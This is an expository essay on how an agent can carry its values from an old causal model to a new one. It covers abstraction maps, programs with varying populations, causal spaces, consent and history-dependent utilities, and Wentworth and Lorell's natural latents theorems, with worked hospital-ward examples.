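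A program of the same kind can model the ward. The ward starts with two patients and enough of its drug for both. Two ambulances are due, and each brings a new patient with probability 0.5. A is the number of admissions, n is the number of patients, and Flip(p) returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For patient i, T[i] is treatment, N1[i] and N2[i] are the nerve signals (1 for high), and C[i] is comfort.

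```
A := Flip(0.5) + Flip(0.5)
n := 2 + A
for i from 1 to n:
    if i <= 2 then T[i] := 1 else T[i] := 0
    if T[i] = 1 then p := 0.1 else p := 0.5
    N1[i] := Flip(p)
    N2[i] := Flip(p)
    if N1[i] = 0 and N2[i] = 0 then C[i] := 1 else C[i] := 0
```

A utility function on this program has to make sense for any number of patients. Two candidates are total comfort, C[1] + … + C[n], and average comfort, which is the total divided by n. The intervention do(A=0) closes the ward to new patients. A starts at 0 and the first line can't change it, so the loop runs twice. As before, a treated patient is comfortable with probability 0.81 and an untreated one with probability 0.25. With two admissions, expected total comfort is 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.12, and expected average comfort is 2.12 / 4 = 0.53.

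| Intervention | Patients | Expected total comfort | Expected average comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(A=0) | 2 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| do(A=1) | 3 | 1.87 | 0.62 |
| do(A=2) | 4 | 2.12 | 0.53 |
| None | 2 to 4 | 1.87 | 0.65 |

Neither maximizing total comfort nor maximizing average comfort looks right in every case. Staff who want to maximize the total should admit everyone, because each new patient with any chance of comfort raises it, however miserable the ward becomes. If they want to maximize the average, they should close the doors, even though this can mean turning away people who need help.

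Part of the trouble is that people who are turned away disappear from the program. Suppose we include them, and give each a 0.1 chance of being comfortable at home. If both ambulances have a patient to bring, there are now four people whatever the staff decide. Admitting both patients gives a total of 2.12 and an average of 0.53, as before. Turning both away gives a total of 1.82 and an average of 0.455, so the staff should admit them under either rule. The two rules always give the same answer when the number of people is fixed, because the total is then a constant times the average.

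Suppose an agent's old model listed exactly two patients. Total and average comfort would have ranked every action the same way, so the agent's old preferences don't favor one over the other. If the agent then adopts the program above, it can express both utility functions but still has to choose between them. No state of the old model corresponds to a ward with four patients, so the pull-back is undefined there unless τ ignores some of them. If τ ignores patients 3 and 4, the agent is indifferent to the comfort of patients who arrive by ambulance.

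### Maps from one program to another

The pull-back does work if the old model was already a program with a varying number of patients. Let the old program be the same as the new one, except that it has no signals and sets C[i] to Flip(0.81) for treated patients and Flip(0.25) for untreated ones. Let τ apply the ward's original map to each patient, so a new world with four patients becomes an old world with four patients. Under every intervention on admissions, both programs give the same probabilities for the number of patients and for who gets treated. Given those facts, comfort is independent across patients in both programs, and each patient has the same chance of comfort in both. The consistency condition therefore holds for the whole ward, so every utility function on the old worlds, including the total and the average, keeps its expected value.

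This argument works only if the same thing counts as one patient in both programs. The corresponding condition may fail for the radar operator. Suppose she wants as many aircraft as possible to land safely, and her old model represented a tight formation as a single aircraft, while her new model represents it as two. If τ merges the two, the pull-back counts two safe landings as one, and someone has to decide how to represent one landing and one crash in the old model. If she counts each aircraft separately, she has changed the utility function.

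Names cause a similar problem even when the numbers agree. On the ward, patient 3 is whoever arrives first, so if the staff turn away the first ambulance, the name may go to the person in the second. This doesn't affect totals or averages, but it matters if the staff want each patient's pain to fall over their stay. Names based on origin, like those in BLOG, avoid the problem because "the patient from the first ambulance" never refers to anyone else.

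Research on causal abstraction has begun to deal with simulators, though so far mostly with a fixed population. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, look for a simple model that can stand in for a slow simulation of many interacting individuals. In their main example, each cell of a square grid is a person who is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person with k infected neighbours catches the disease with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, and a lockdown sets α to 0. The map τ turns everyone's states into the totals the policymaker cares about. The researchers then use a computer to search for the simple model and the matching of interventions that fit best. Simple models trained only on runs without interventions mispredicted the effects of interventions and could lead policymakers to choose worse policies, while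 those trained on runs with interventions followed the simulator closely.

Dyer and colleagues take τ as given, reasoning that policymakers generally know which totals matter to them. They measure error as an average over interventions, weighted by how much the policymaker cares about each, whereas Rischel and Weichwald use the largest error. A model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about a policy that nobody expected to use. An agent that searches for the best policy might pick that policy because of the error.

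*Causal Abstraction* (2023) comes closer to handling a changing set of objects. It treats bubble sort, a simple method for sorting a list, as a causal model with infinitely many variables, so that one model covers lists of every length. For any particular list, the surplus variables go unused. It also identifies abstract interpretation, which computer scientists have used since the 1970s to check programs without running them in full detail, as a special case of constructive abstraction. Other definitions still begin with two sets of variables. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) uses a partial map between the settings of two given sets, and *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) maps the relevant variables of one model onto those of another.

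### How programs fare against the obstructions

Programs solve the problem of a changing population in one important case, where both models let the population vary and agree on who the individuals are. The ward example provides a definition, a short proof and a worked translation for that case. None of this work resolves the case in which the models divide the world into different individuals. Ibeling and Icard also still use a list of variables, but theirs is infinite and includes "the 77th aircraft" whether or not such an aircraft exists. Their definition allows us to set C[9] to 1 on a ward with four patients. A utility function that adds up every C[i] with a value would then count the comfort of a patient who isn't there, so it has to check n first.

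If anything, choosing variables gets harder, because someone now has to decide what counts as an object as well as which of its properties matter. The rival map τ′, which counts untreated patients as comfortable when both signals are high, also works patient by patient and passes every test based on admissions.

Programs handle deterministic overlap no better than equations do. The ward program calculates comfort from the signals, but if we block that write and hold C[1] at 1, the program still finishes, with a "comfortable" patient whose signals are both high. Icard accepts that his framework blurs the difference between causing something and being part of its definition. It treats "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken" the same way as "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue".

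If the fit is inexact, the error can depend on the population's size. Suppose the old model overstates each treated patient's chance of comfort by 0.0356, as in the earlier example where it was 0.81 instead of 0.7744. Average comfort on a ward of treated patients is then off by 0.0356 however many there are, but total comfort is off by 3.56 for a hundred patients and by more for a larger ward. Rischel and Weichwald's bound grows with the range of the utilities, so it puts no limit on the error in total comfort if the population's size is unlimited.

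Programs can run feedback loops that equations can't solve, but the result may depend on the starting state, or the program may never produce one. For the ward's loop between calm staff (S) and comfortable patients (C), the lines C := S and S := C leave both variables at S's starting value, so the modeller chooses between the two solutions by choosing a starting state. For the loop with no solution, a program that repeats C := S and S := 1 − C switches back and forth forever. The programs in the 2019 theorem avoid both problems by excluding loops.

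When something people value has no counterpart in the new model, the model can record this by giving it the value "undefined". For example, it could mark the balance of every patient's humours as undefined, which is more accurate than marking them as always in balance. The utility function still needs a rule for handling undefined values. If no values are defined, their total is zero and their average is undefined, and the staff can't work out from either result what they should want instead.

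It might seem that programs must capture dependence on process, since they run step by step. But the definitions look only at the values a program has written, and two programs count as equivalent if those values match under every intervention. A program that records a patient's consent before the treatment can be equivalent to one that records it afterwards. The order of events matters to the utility function only if the modeller makes it a variable, as with equations. (Rule-based models and processes in continuous time represent the order of events more directly.)

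## Can a causal model represent how an outcome came about?

Much of what people care about is how an outcome came about. A court that convicts a guilty man after a rigged trial reaches the correct verdict through an unfair process, and a prize jury will treat two identical poems differently if one poet copied hers. Consent is a simpler case because at first we only need to know whether it came before the act.

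### Two patients with the same record

The two patients from earlier both end the day with a signed consent form (K=1) and a treatment (T=1) on record. Ruth signed at nine and was treated at ten, while Omar was treated at nine and signed at ten. A utility function on final records assigns both cases the same value.

A utility function on histories can represent how an outcome came about. Suppose a history records the hours at which a patient signs and is treated. It is worth 1 if the patient ends up comfortable and 0 otherwise, minus 0.6 if treatment came before the signature. Treated patients are comfortable with probability 0.81, so asking first is worth 0.81, treating first is worth 0.21, and doing nothing is worth 0.25. Staff with these values would rather leave a patient untreated than treat first and ask later. No utility function on final records can produce this ranking, because both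 ways of treating lead to the same records with the same probabilities.

### The whole history as one variable

A defender of variable-based models would make the whole history a variable, H. If the ward has eight hourly rounds and two kinds of event, and each event happens in one round or never, H has 9 × 9 = 81 values, while there are four possible final records. With ten kinds of event, there are about 3.5 billion histories and 1,024 final records. The number of histories is large but finite, and the utility function is an ordinary function of H.

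Interventions are hard to represent with H because setting H fixes both hours at once. "Have the patient sign at nine" doesn't specify a single value of H, since nine of the 81 histories fit it. Which of the nine would occur depends on how the doctor responds to a signature, and the model no longer represents that mechanism separately.

*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the general problem with a die. If we make a six certain, the other five faces become impossible. Their impossibility is part of what it means to make a six certain, not an effect of the six. In the same way, making "signs at nine" certain rules out the 72 histories that don't fit, and a model with only H can't distinguish this exclusion from the doctor's response.

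We can repair the model by cutting the history into parts. *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Boeken and Mooij, 2024) does this for continuous time. A variable can be a quantity's entire path, such as a patient's pain over a whole day, and an operation called time-splitting cuts the path at chosen moments. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) isolates a single moment with five variables: the start, the stretch before the moment, the moment itself, the stretch after it, and the end. Someone has to choose the cuts, so this method still requires choosing variables.

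When a model tracks a quantity over time, "setting" that quantity can also mean different things. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) mentions three options: fixing its value at one moment, fixing its whole path over time, or holding it constant forever. The choice matters because an effect may be temporary. For example, a painkiller that works at nine may have worn off by ten. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) draws a related distinction between changing a system's state and changing one of its parameters.

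In a structural causal model where K=1 means that a signed consent form is on file, do(K=1) replaces the mechanism that normally computes K from the patient's decision. The signed form then appears on file whatever the patient decided, which would ordinarily be called forgery. An agent that evaluates its plans with such interventions will count forged forms as consent, unless the model also includes the patient's decision and the utility function checks it.

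### Causal spaces

Park and colleagues replace the equations with a "causal space". It starts with a set of possible outcomes, which can be whole histories, and a probability distribution over them. Each outcome must be made up of separate components, possibly infinitely many, such as one for each moment. For every set of components, a causal kernel gives the probability of every event after someone sets those components. An intervention puts a chosen distribution on some of the components, and the kernel determines the resulting probabilities for the rest. Two axioms require that setting no components leaves the original distribution unchanged, and that the components we set keep the distribution we gave them.

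If the components have times, we can require that setting a later one never affects an earlier one. Park and colleagues illustrate this with Brownian motion, the path of a randomly jittering particle. Observing the particle at zero at time 1 tells us something about where it was before, but moving it there leaves its earlier path unchanged and makes the particle jump. A structural causal model can't represent this process moment by moment, because there is always another moment between any two, so no moment is a direct cause of a later one.

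Loops cause no difficulty either. In the paper's rice market, if the government fixes supply at 3 million tonnes, the price averages 4,500 won per kilogram. If it fixes the price at 6,000 won instead, farmers grow an average of 4 million tonnes. Supply and price affect each other, but there are no equations to solve because the modeller specifies both responses directly.

We can do the same for the ward's unsolvable loop, in which calm staff make patients comfortable and comfortable patients make the staff relax their attention. A program that keeps updating the two variables in turn passes through all four combinations equally often. A causal space can record that each combination has probability 0.25, and that patients are always comfortable if somebody keeps the staff calm. Expected comfort is then 0.5 without intervention and 1 with it. However, the modeller has to know these answers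 already, and a causal space with n components needs 2ⁿ kernels. Park and colleagues expect structural models to remain much more useful wherever they apply.

### Maps between causal spaces

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) defines a map from one causal space to another. The map assigns each detailed component to a coarse one and computes each coarse value from the components assigned to it. It must reproduce the coarse probabilities and meet the consistency condition for interventions. The assignment of components determines which interventions correspond, so there is no separate ω to choose. Composing two such abstractions gives another. If the map is deterministic and reaches every coarse value, at most one coarse causal space is compatible with it.

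This is enough to translate the staff's views on consent. The old model has the components k, t and comfort, and the new one has k, t and the two nerve signals. The map keeps the hours unchanged and merges the signals into comfort as before. Treated patients are comfortable with probability 0.81 in both models, whatever the hours, so the map meets the definition. The argument that showed equal expected utilities for final states also works for histories. In the new model, asking first still has an expected utility of 0.81 and treating first 0.21, although nobody wrote a preference about consent into that model. With only two events, an ordinary structural model with k and t as variables would work equally well, but causal spaces extend the result to continuous time.

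Buchholz and colleagues place no condition on time, however, so their definition allows maps that reverse the order of events. Suppose a clerk brings the form at nine or ten and the doctor comes at nine or ten, each decided by a separate coin toss. A map that swaps nine and ten for both events keeps all the probabilities the same, and setting one hour has no effect on the other, so the map meets the definition. But it turns "signs at nine, treatment at ten" into "signs at ten, treatment at nine", and the pulled-back utility function penalizes the doctor for asking first. We can exclude such maps by also requiring that maps preserve the order of clock times. Combining two maps that preserve this order gives another that does.

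The definition also covers loops. Suppose each nerve signal is high with probability 0.1 when the staff are calm and 0.5 when they are tense. The staff are then calm with probability 0.9 if the patient is comfortable and 0.3 if not. If staff and patient keep responding to each other in turn, the patient is comfortable 63% of the time in the long run. The staff react only to whether both signals are low, so merging the signals into comfort is again a valid map. In both models, expected comfort is 0.63 if nobody intervenes and 0.81 if somebody keeps the staff calm. Rubenstein and colleagues' condition also allows loops, but only if the equations have a unique solution under every intervention.

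*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* proposes studying causal effects on events directly, without building a second, coarser model. We would treat "signs before treatment" as an event in the new space and ask which interventions change its probability. In the paper's example, forcing a traveller to buy insurance raises the probability of a high-danger trip from 0.2 to 0.3. But somebody still has to find the event in the new space that matches the old idea of consent, which is the hard part of the translation.

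### Equilibria that depend on the past

Many causal models describe only the state a system settles into and leave out the path it took to get there. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) hypothesizes that structural causal models in general are compressed versions of dynamical models, with everything about time removed. A model compressed this way can't express values about the order of events. In some systems, even the final resting state depends on the past in a way that structural equations don't capture.

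Blom, Bongers and Mooij show this with a common chemical reaction. An enzyme binds to a substance, called its substrate, to form a complex, which then releases a product and frees the enzyme. New substrate flows in at a constant rate, and the product drains away. When the reaction settles, the four concentrations stop changing, which gives one equation for each. With the reaction rates in the paper's simulations, the complex settles at 0.364, and the substrate level multiplied by the free enzyme level must equal 0.509. A substrate level of 0.8 with a free enzyme level of 0.636 satisfies the equations, but so does a substrate level of 0.311 with a free enzyme level of 1.636. Which of these occurs depends on the total amount of enzyme, free and bound, which the reaction never changes. The total is 1 for the higher substrate level and 2 for the lower one. A doctor who wants the substrate level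 below 0.5 can't determine from the equations whether she will succeed.

Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model of these four concentrations can fix this. If somebody holds three constant, the fourth settles where its rate of change is zero. This condition determines each of the four structural equations. The equations don't include the starting amounts, and together they have many solutions.

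An alternative, the causal constraints model, is a list of constraints, each with a record of the interventions under which it still holds. In a model of an enzyme reaction, one constraint is that total enzyme keeps its starting value. This constraint holds unless somebody sets the free enzyme or the complex. An intervention adds a constraint for each variable it sets and removes the constraints it breaks. Holding the free enzyme at 2, for example, removes the constraint on total enzyme, and the substrate then settles at 0.255 from any starting point.

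The loop between calm staff and comfortable patients works the same way if we measure both on a scale from 0 to 1 and let each drift towards the other at the same speed. Structural equations specify only that the two end up equal. But their sum never changes, so both settle at the average of their starting values. If comfort starts at 0.2 and calm at 1, both end at 0.6. But if somebody holds calm at 1, their sum is no longer fixed, and comfort rises to 1.

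Some systems never settle into a resting state. In a standard model of deer and wolves, the two populations rise and fall forever unless they start exactly in balance. The structural equations still give the balance point as a solution, while the causal constraints model correctly has no solution. A utility function on resting states is then undefined, so the agent has to value histories instead.

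Causal constraints models also help with deterministic overlap, because a constraint can hold under every intervention. Blom and colleagues use this to model both the amounts of oil and vinegar in a salad dressing and their proportions. On the ward, we could add a constraint that comfort means two low signals. Setting comfort to 1 and both signals to high then has no solution, so the model no longer describes an impossible patient. Setting only comfort to 0 still leaves it ambiguous which signals are high.

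Blom and colleagues prove that a matching causal constraints model exists for any dynamical system whose equations have a unique solution under every intervention. Intervening on the system and then letting it settle gives the same result as converting it to the constraints model and then intervening. This is a commuting square between a model with time and one without it, but Blom and colleagues don't define a map between two causal constraints models. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, prove that causal constraints models are equivalent to a simpler kind of model, which lists the possible outcomes of each allowed intervention in each context. An outcome can be an entire history, though these simpler models don't have causal graphs.

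### Did consent make the difference?

Suppose two patients both sign consent forms at nine and are treated at ten. Dr Lind treats only patients who have signed, while Dr Marsh treats everyone and never looks at the forms. The two histories are identical, so even a utility function on histories gives them the same value, although only Dr Lind's patient was treated because she agreed to it.

To separate the two cases, we need to know what would have happened if the patient had not signed. *Counterfactual Resimulation for Causal Analysis of Rule-Based Models* (Laurent, Yang and Fontana, 2018) presents a method for answering such questions in molecular biology. The models consist of rules, each describing a local change, the conditions it needs and how fast it happens. A simulation produces a sequence of events, and the causes are these events instead of variables.

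In their example, an enzyme called a kinase can attach a chemical tag to another protein while the two are bound together. Tagging is slow, and the proteins usually separate quickly, but they stay together longer if the kinase carries a tag of its own. In one run, the proteins bind and separate, the kinase gains its own tag, they bind again, and the kinase tags the other protein. Earlier methods were designed to find the events that made later ones possible, so they leave out the kinase's own tag, which isn't required for tagging the other protein. But without it, the proteins would probably have separated before the tagging could happen.

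Laurent and colleagues imagine that every possible event has a bell that rings at random times. The event happens if its conditions hold when the bell rings. An intervention blocks either a single event or every use of a rule from some time on. The computer then replays the run, keeping the original timing wherever it is known from the original run and drawing new random times only for events that were impossible in the original and have become possible. When the intervention blocks the kinase's own tag, the proteins almost always separate before the tagging can happen.

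They also prove that if blocking events makes another event disappear, there is always a chain of events, each enabling or preventing the next, that leads from a blocked event to the missing one. The chain contains an even number of preventions. In this example there are two, since the kinase's own tag prevents a separation that would have prevented the tagging.

For the two doctors, we block the signature and replay the day. Dr Lind's rule requires a form, so the treatment no longer happens. Dr Marsh's rule doesn't, so her bell rings at ten and the treatment goes ahead. Feedback needs no special handling in rule-based models, because each event changes the state in which the next one occurs. But interventions can only block events, so we can stop the patient signing but can't make the patient sign. Laurent and colleagues also don't define a map from one rule-based model to another.

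The replay assumes that the same chance events would have occurred if the patient had refused. *Counterfactual Spaces* makes this assumption optional. Suppose a third doctor ignores the forms and tosses a coin to decide whom to treat. If the coin would have landed the same way after a refusal, every patient she treated would still have been treated. If refusing would have led to a fresh toss, only half of them would have been. Both descriptions predict the same results for every experiment on the ward, so experiments can't show which is right. A counterfactual space lets the modeller choose either description or anything in between. The modeller can also use it to compare worlds without any intervention, for example to ask whether a student who skipped a class and failed would have passed if we had seen her attend.

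### Order, reasons and loops

Dependence on process is a solved problem when the value concerns only the order of events, both models record when the same events happen, and the map preserves the order of those times. The ward with k and t is an example. If the old model doesn't record times, its utility function never distinguished Ruth from Omar, so a better map can't supply that preference.

Other maps between models that include time mostly remove detail. Boeken and Mooij show how to leave out some of a model's variables without changing the predicted effects on the rest. They also define subsampling, which keeps only chosen moments. A model that records only at noon which forms are on file and which patients have had treatment can't distinguish Ruth's case from Omar's. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), the abstraction maps still sort the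 detailed variables into separate groups.

Nobody has shown how to translate values that depend on whether consent made the difference. Resimulation and counterfactual spaces can express that condition precisely, but the maps between causal spaces preserve only the effects of interventions. A map can therefore match a ward where the same coin toss would have occurred after a refusal with one where refusing would have led to a fresh toss. Counterfactual causal spaces are causal spaces, so the 2024 definition of these maps applies to them, but it allows a map to mix components of different worlds.

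Feedback does not prevent a translation if someone supplies the probabilities of the outcomes under each intervention. For systems that settle into a resting state, a causal constraints model can derive that state from the dynamics and the starting point. How the day began on the ward then determines which of the two solutions holds, everyone content or everyone miserable.

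## When must two agents' models share a concept?

In every framework so far, someone has had to supply the abstraction map τ. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such a map must exist, whatever the new model contains. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain their observations with different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that a model posits to explain observations but that is not directly observed, like comfort in the old ward model or the nerve signals in the new one. Alice wants to know, without seeing Bob's model, whether her latent is a function of his. If Alice holds the old model and Bob the new one, that function is τ, and she can use it to pull back her utility function.

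Two agents can make the same predictions without sharing concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the point that two theories can predict exactly the same things with completely different inner workings. But people do seem to share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to search through everything the word could mean.

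### Mediation and redundancy

The theory uses two quantities from information theory, both measured in bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X, and it is zero when X determines Y. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is how much learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y, on average, when we already know Z. It is zero when X and Y are independent given Z.

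Alice and Bob divide what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is a mediator if it explains all the dependence between the parts:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0, or at most ε_med in the approximate case.

A latent R is redundant if either part alone is enough to determine it:

H(R|X₁) = 0 and H(R|X₂) = 0, or both at most ε_red in the approximate case.

Wentworth and Lorell define the mediation error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two parts equals the mutual information above. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can measure the temperature from any large enough chunk of the gas, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one chunk teaches us almost nothing about those in another chunk far away.

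### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant latent R. The reason is that both parts of the data carry R, so R is something they share, and everything they share has to go through Λ. Wentworth and Lorell prove this by rearranging diagrams, but there is a shorter proof with entropies. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors for X₁ and X₂. We first split our uncertainty about R, given Λ, into what X₁ would resolve and what it would leave:

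H(R|Λ) = I(R;X₁|Λ) + H(R|Λ,X₁)

The last term is at most ε₁, because X₁ almost determines R. For the other term, giving somebody X₂ as well as R can only increase what they know about X₁, so

I(R;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(R;X₁|Λ,X₂)

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second is at most ε₂, because someone who knows X₂ has at most ε₂ bits left to learn about R. Adding everything up gives

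H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell state the bound as ε_med + 2ε_red, using the larger redundancy error twice.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so every mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it is a mediator and so determines every other redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same two parts determine each other, so they are the same variable with different labels.

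A small entropy also means that translation rarely fails. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low entropy implies that some function gives the right value with high probability. It does, because by a standard inequality, if h bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong with probability at most h/2. If Alice's utilities lie between 0 and 1, the expected utility she computes from Bob's latent is off by at most h/2.

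### The translatability theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

One direction follows from applying the theorem above to Bob's mediator. The other uses the fact that X₁ is itself a mediator, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. The same is true of X₂, so Bob could use either one as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each of them, which is the redundancy condition. The argument also works approximately, because if every mediator determines her latent to within ε bits, then so do X₁ and X₂.

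The converse needs two assumptions. First, Alice's latent must be a mediator. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might use but explains nothing. Second, the guarantee must cover every mediator Bob could have chosen, because Alice's latent may be a function of the one he actually uses without being natural.

### Comfort as a natural latent

We can apply the theorem to the ward by adding two observations: X₁, what a patient tells the nurse, and X₂, what the doctor sees in the patient's face. Suppose at first that each always reveals whether the patient is comfortable, and that they are otherwise unrelated. Comfort is then a natural latent in the old model. In the new model, X₁ and X₂ depend on the two nerve signals, so the pair of signals is a mediator. By the theorem, comfort must be a function of the signals.

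We can also find the function by checking what the new model predicts the patient will say for each setting of the signals. Patients say they are comfortable if both signals are low, and otherwise say they aren't. This gives us the original τ without having to guess it. It also rules out the map based on small pupils, which constructive abstraction couldn't exclude, and the rival map τ′, which factored sets couldn't exclude. Both maps count as comfortable some patients who say they aren't.

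Suppose the answer and the face are each misleading 2% of the time, independently, and the ward treats half its patients. The redundancy error is then 0.14 bits for each, and the theorem guarantees only that the signals leave at most 0.28 bits of uncertainty about comfort, so a translation could be wrong for up to 14% of patients. If the staff instead collect three independent answers and three independent looks at the face, each redundancy error falls below 0.01 bits and the limit on wrong translations falls below 1%. Both limits overstate the possible error here, because the signals determine comfort exactly.

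### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Once she knows the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias is an exact mediator. Let R be whether heads came up at least half the time in the first batch. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second almost does, because heads usually come up at least half the time in both batches or in neither.

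With one flip in each batch, the second flip matches the first with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about R. Wentworth and Lorell calculate 0.058 bits for 1,000 flips. The other figures below follow from the same model.

| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about R given the second batch (redundancy error) | Uncertainty about R given the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 bits | 0.72 bits |
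| 100 | 0.18 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.058 bits | 0.041 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.018 bits | 0.013 bits |

For batches of n flips, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is because the two batches are likely to lean in different directions only if the bias is in a narrow range around one half, whose width shrinks in the same proportion. For 1,000 flips, the general bound is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines R with no error, so the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The true value is 0.041 bits.

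This example illustrates the theorem, but neither variable in it is a natural latent. R isn't a mediator, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time usually have the same R. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits of information, and R accounts for less than one bit. The bias is a mediator, but it isn't redundant, because no finite batch determines it exactly. Rounding the bias doesn't solve the problem, because with fine rounding the two batches often give different rounded values, and with coarse rounding they share information that the rounded value leaves out. More flips allow finer rounding but never make both errors small at once.

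Wentworth and Lorell list the bias of a die as an intuitive example of a natural latent, but I think it meets their own definition only if it has just a few possible values. Suppose Carol knows that her coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time. One flip leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about which it is, ten flips leave 0.32, and a hundred leave 0.00006. In this case the bias is a natural latent, and the error shrinks much faster than in the table.

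Groups of flips also work better as observations than single flips, because we can learn little about the bias from one flip. Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing many observations into a few large chunks, partly because their error bounds grow with the number of observations.

### Latents with noise in them

A looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, replaces the redundancy condition with I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε. Each part of the data must give nearly all the information about Λ that both parts give together, but it need not determine Λ. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a reader gives the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goosebumps, depending on the temperature. If the mirror is foggy exactly when the skin is smooth, seeing either one gives us as much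 information about the temperature as seeing both. We still don't know the exact temperature, so it is a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. Whether it is warm enough for fog is a deterministic natural latent, because either observation settles it.

Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data than deterministic ones, because we only need to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. But they give a weaker guarantee, because a stochastic natural latent still qualifies after we add random noise to it, and another agent's model could not determine that noise. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good.

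If the errors are zero, the table of probabilities for X₁ and X₂ splits into blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each block and no probability outside the blocks. We can identify the block from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so the name of the block is a deterministic natural latent.

The approximate case took much longer. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* as a first step. They replaced Λ with a new latent, sampled from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone, so that redundancy holds exactly on one side. They believed they had proved that the error on the other side was at most nine times the original error.

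Their proof first mixed Λ with a constant, which scaled all the errors down together, so they only had to consider tiny errors. This let them replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with an ordinary squared distance. Three steps then connected the distributions they wanted to compare. Each step was at most √(ε/2) long, so the total distance was at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring it gave the factor of nine.

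A day later they posted the full proof, which used this result, that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the second step fails. The squared distance is a good approximation only when the ratio of the two probabilities being compared is close to 1. Mixing in a constant shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't get closer to 1. With Lorell's help, they found cases where the error grows by an arbitrarily large factor.

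Lorell's replacement, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), uses that divergence because its square root obeys the triangle inequality. Rischel and Weichwald chose the square root for causal abstractions for the same reason. The original latent has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and mediation error ε_med. If we draw the new latent from X₁, its first redundancy error is zero, its second is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and its mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². If all three original errors are 0.01, none of the new errors exceeds 0.09, which is the same factor of nine as in the failed proof. But this result repairs only the resampling step, and it uses a different measure from the translatability theorem.

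Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, then attacked the conjecture directly. They began with latents that are always available. A constant is perfectly redundant, and its only error is the mutual information between the two parts. A latent that copies one part is a perfect mediator, and its only error is the uncertainty about that part given the other. As Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, explains, the better of these has an error of at most

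min[I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁)]

They hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that no stochastic latent could have much less error than the formula gives, but a reader found a counterexample. In it, X₁ and X₂ are strings of random bits whose first halves are the same and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but for strings of 2,000 bits the formula gives 1,000 bits of error. Still, in their numerical searches over small cases, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

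In August 2026 Lorell published a proof of the conjecture, which he obtained with the help of language models and wrote in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He proved that the total deterministic error is at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error, and later contributors reduced the multiple to 96. The bound is still too loose to be of much practical use. For Carol's coin with every bias equally likely, the bias has stochastic errors that add up to about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with at most about 96 bits of error, but a constant latent has only 3.9 bits.

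### Agreement on predictions

According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice and Bob need to agree only about the parts of the world that Alice's latent connects. They can learn from different sources and disagree about the rest. This matters for value translation because an agent usually adopts a new model for its better predictions, so the theorem can apply only where the old model was already right. In Wentworth and Lorell's example from physics, general relativity has to agree with Newton's theory of gravity in the cases that Newton's theory predicted correctly.

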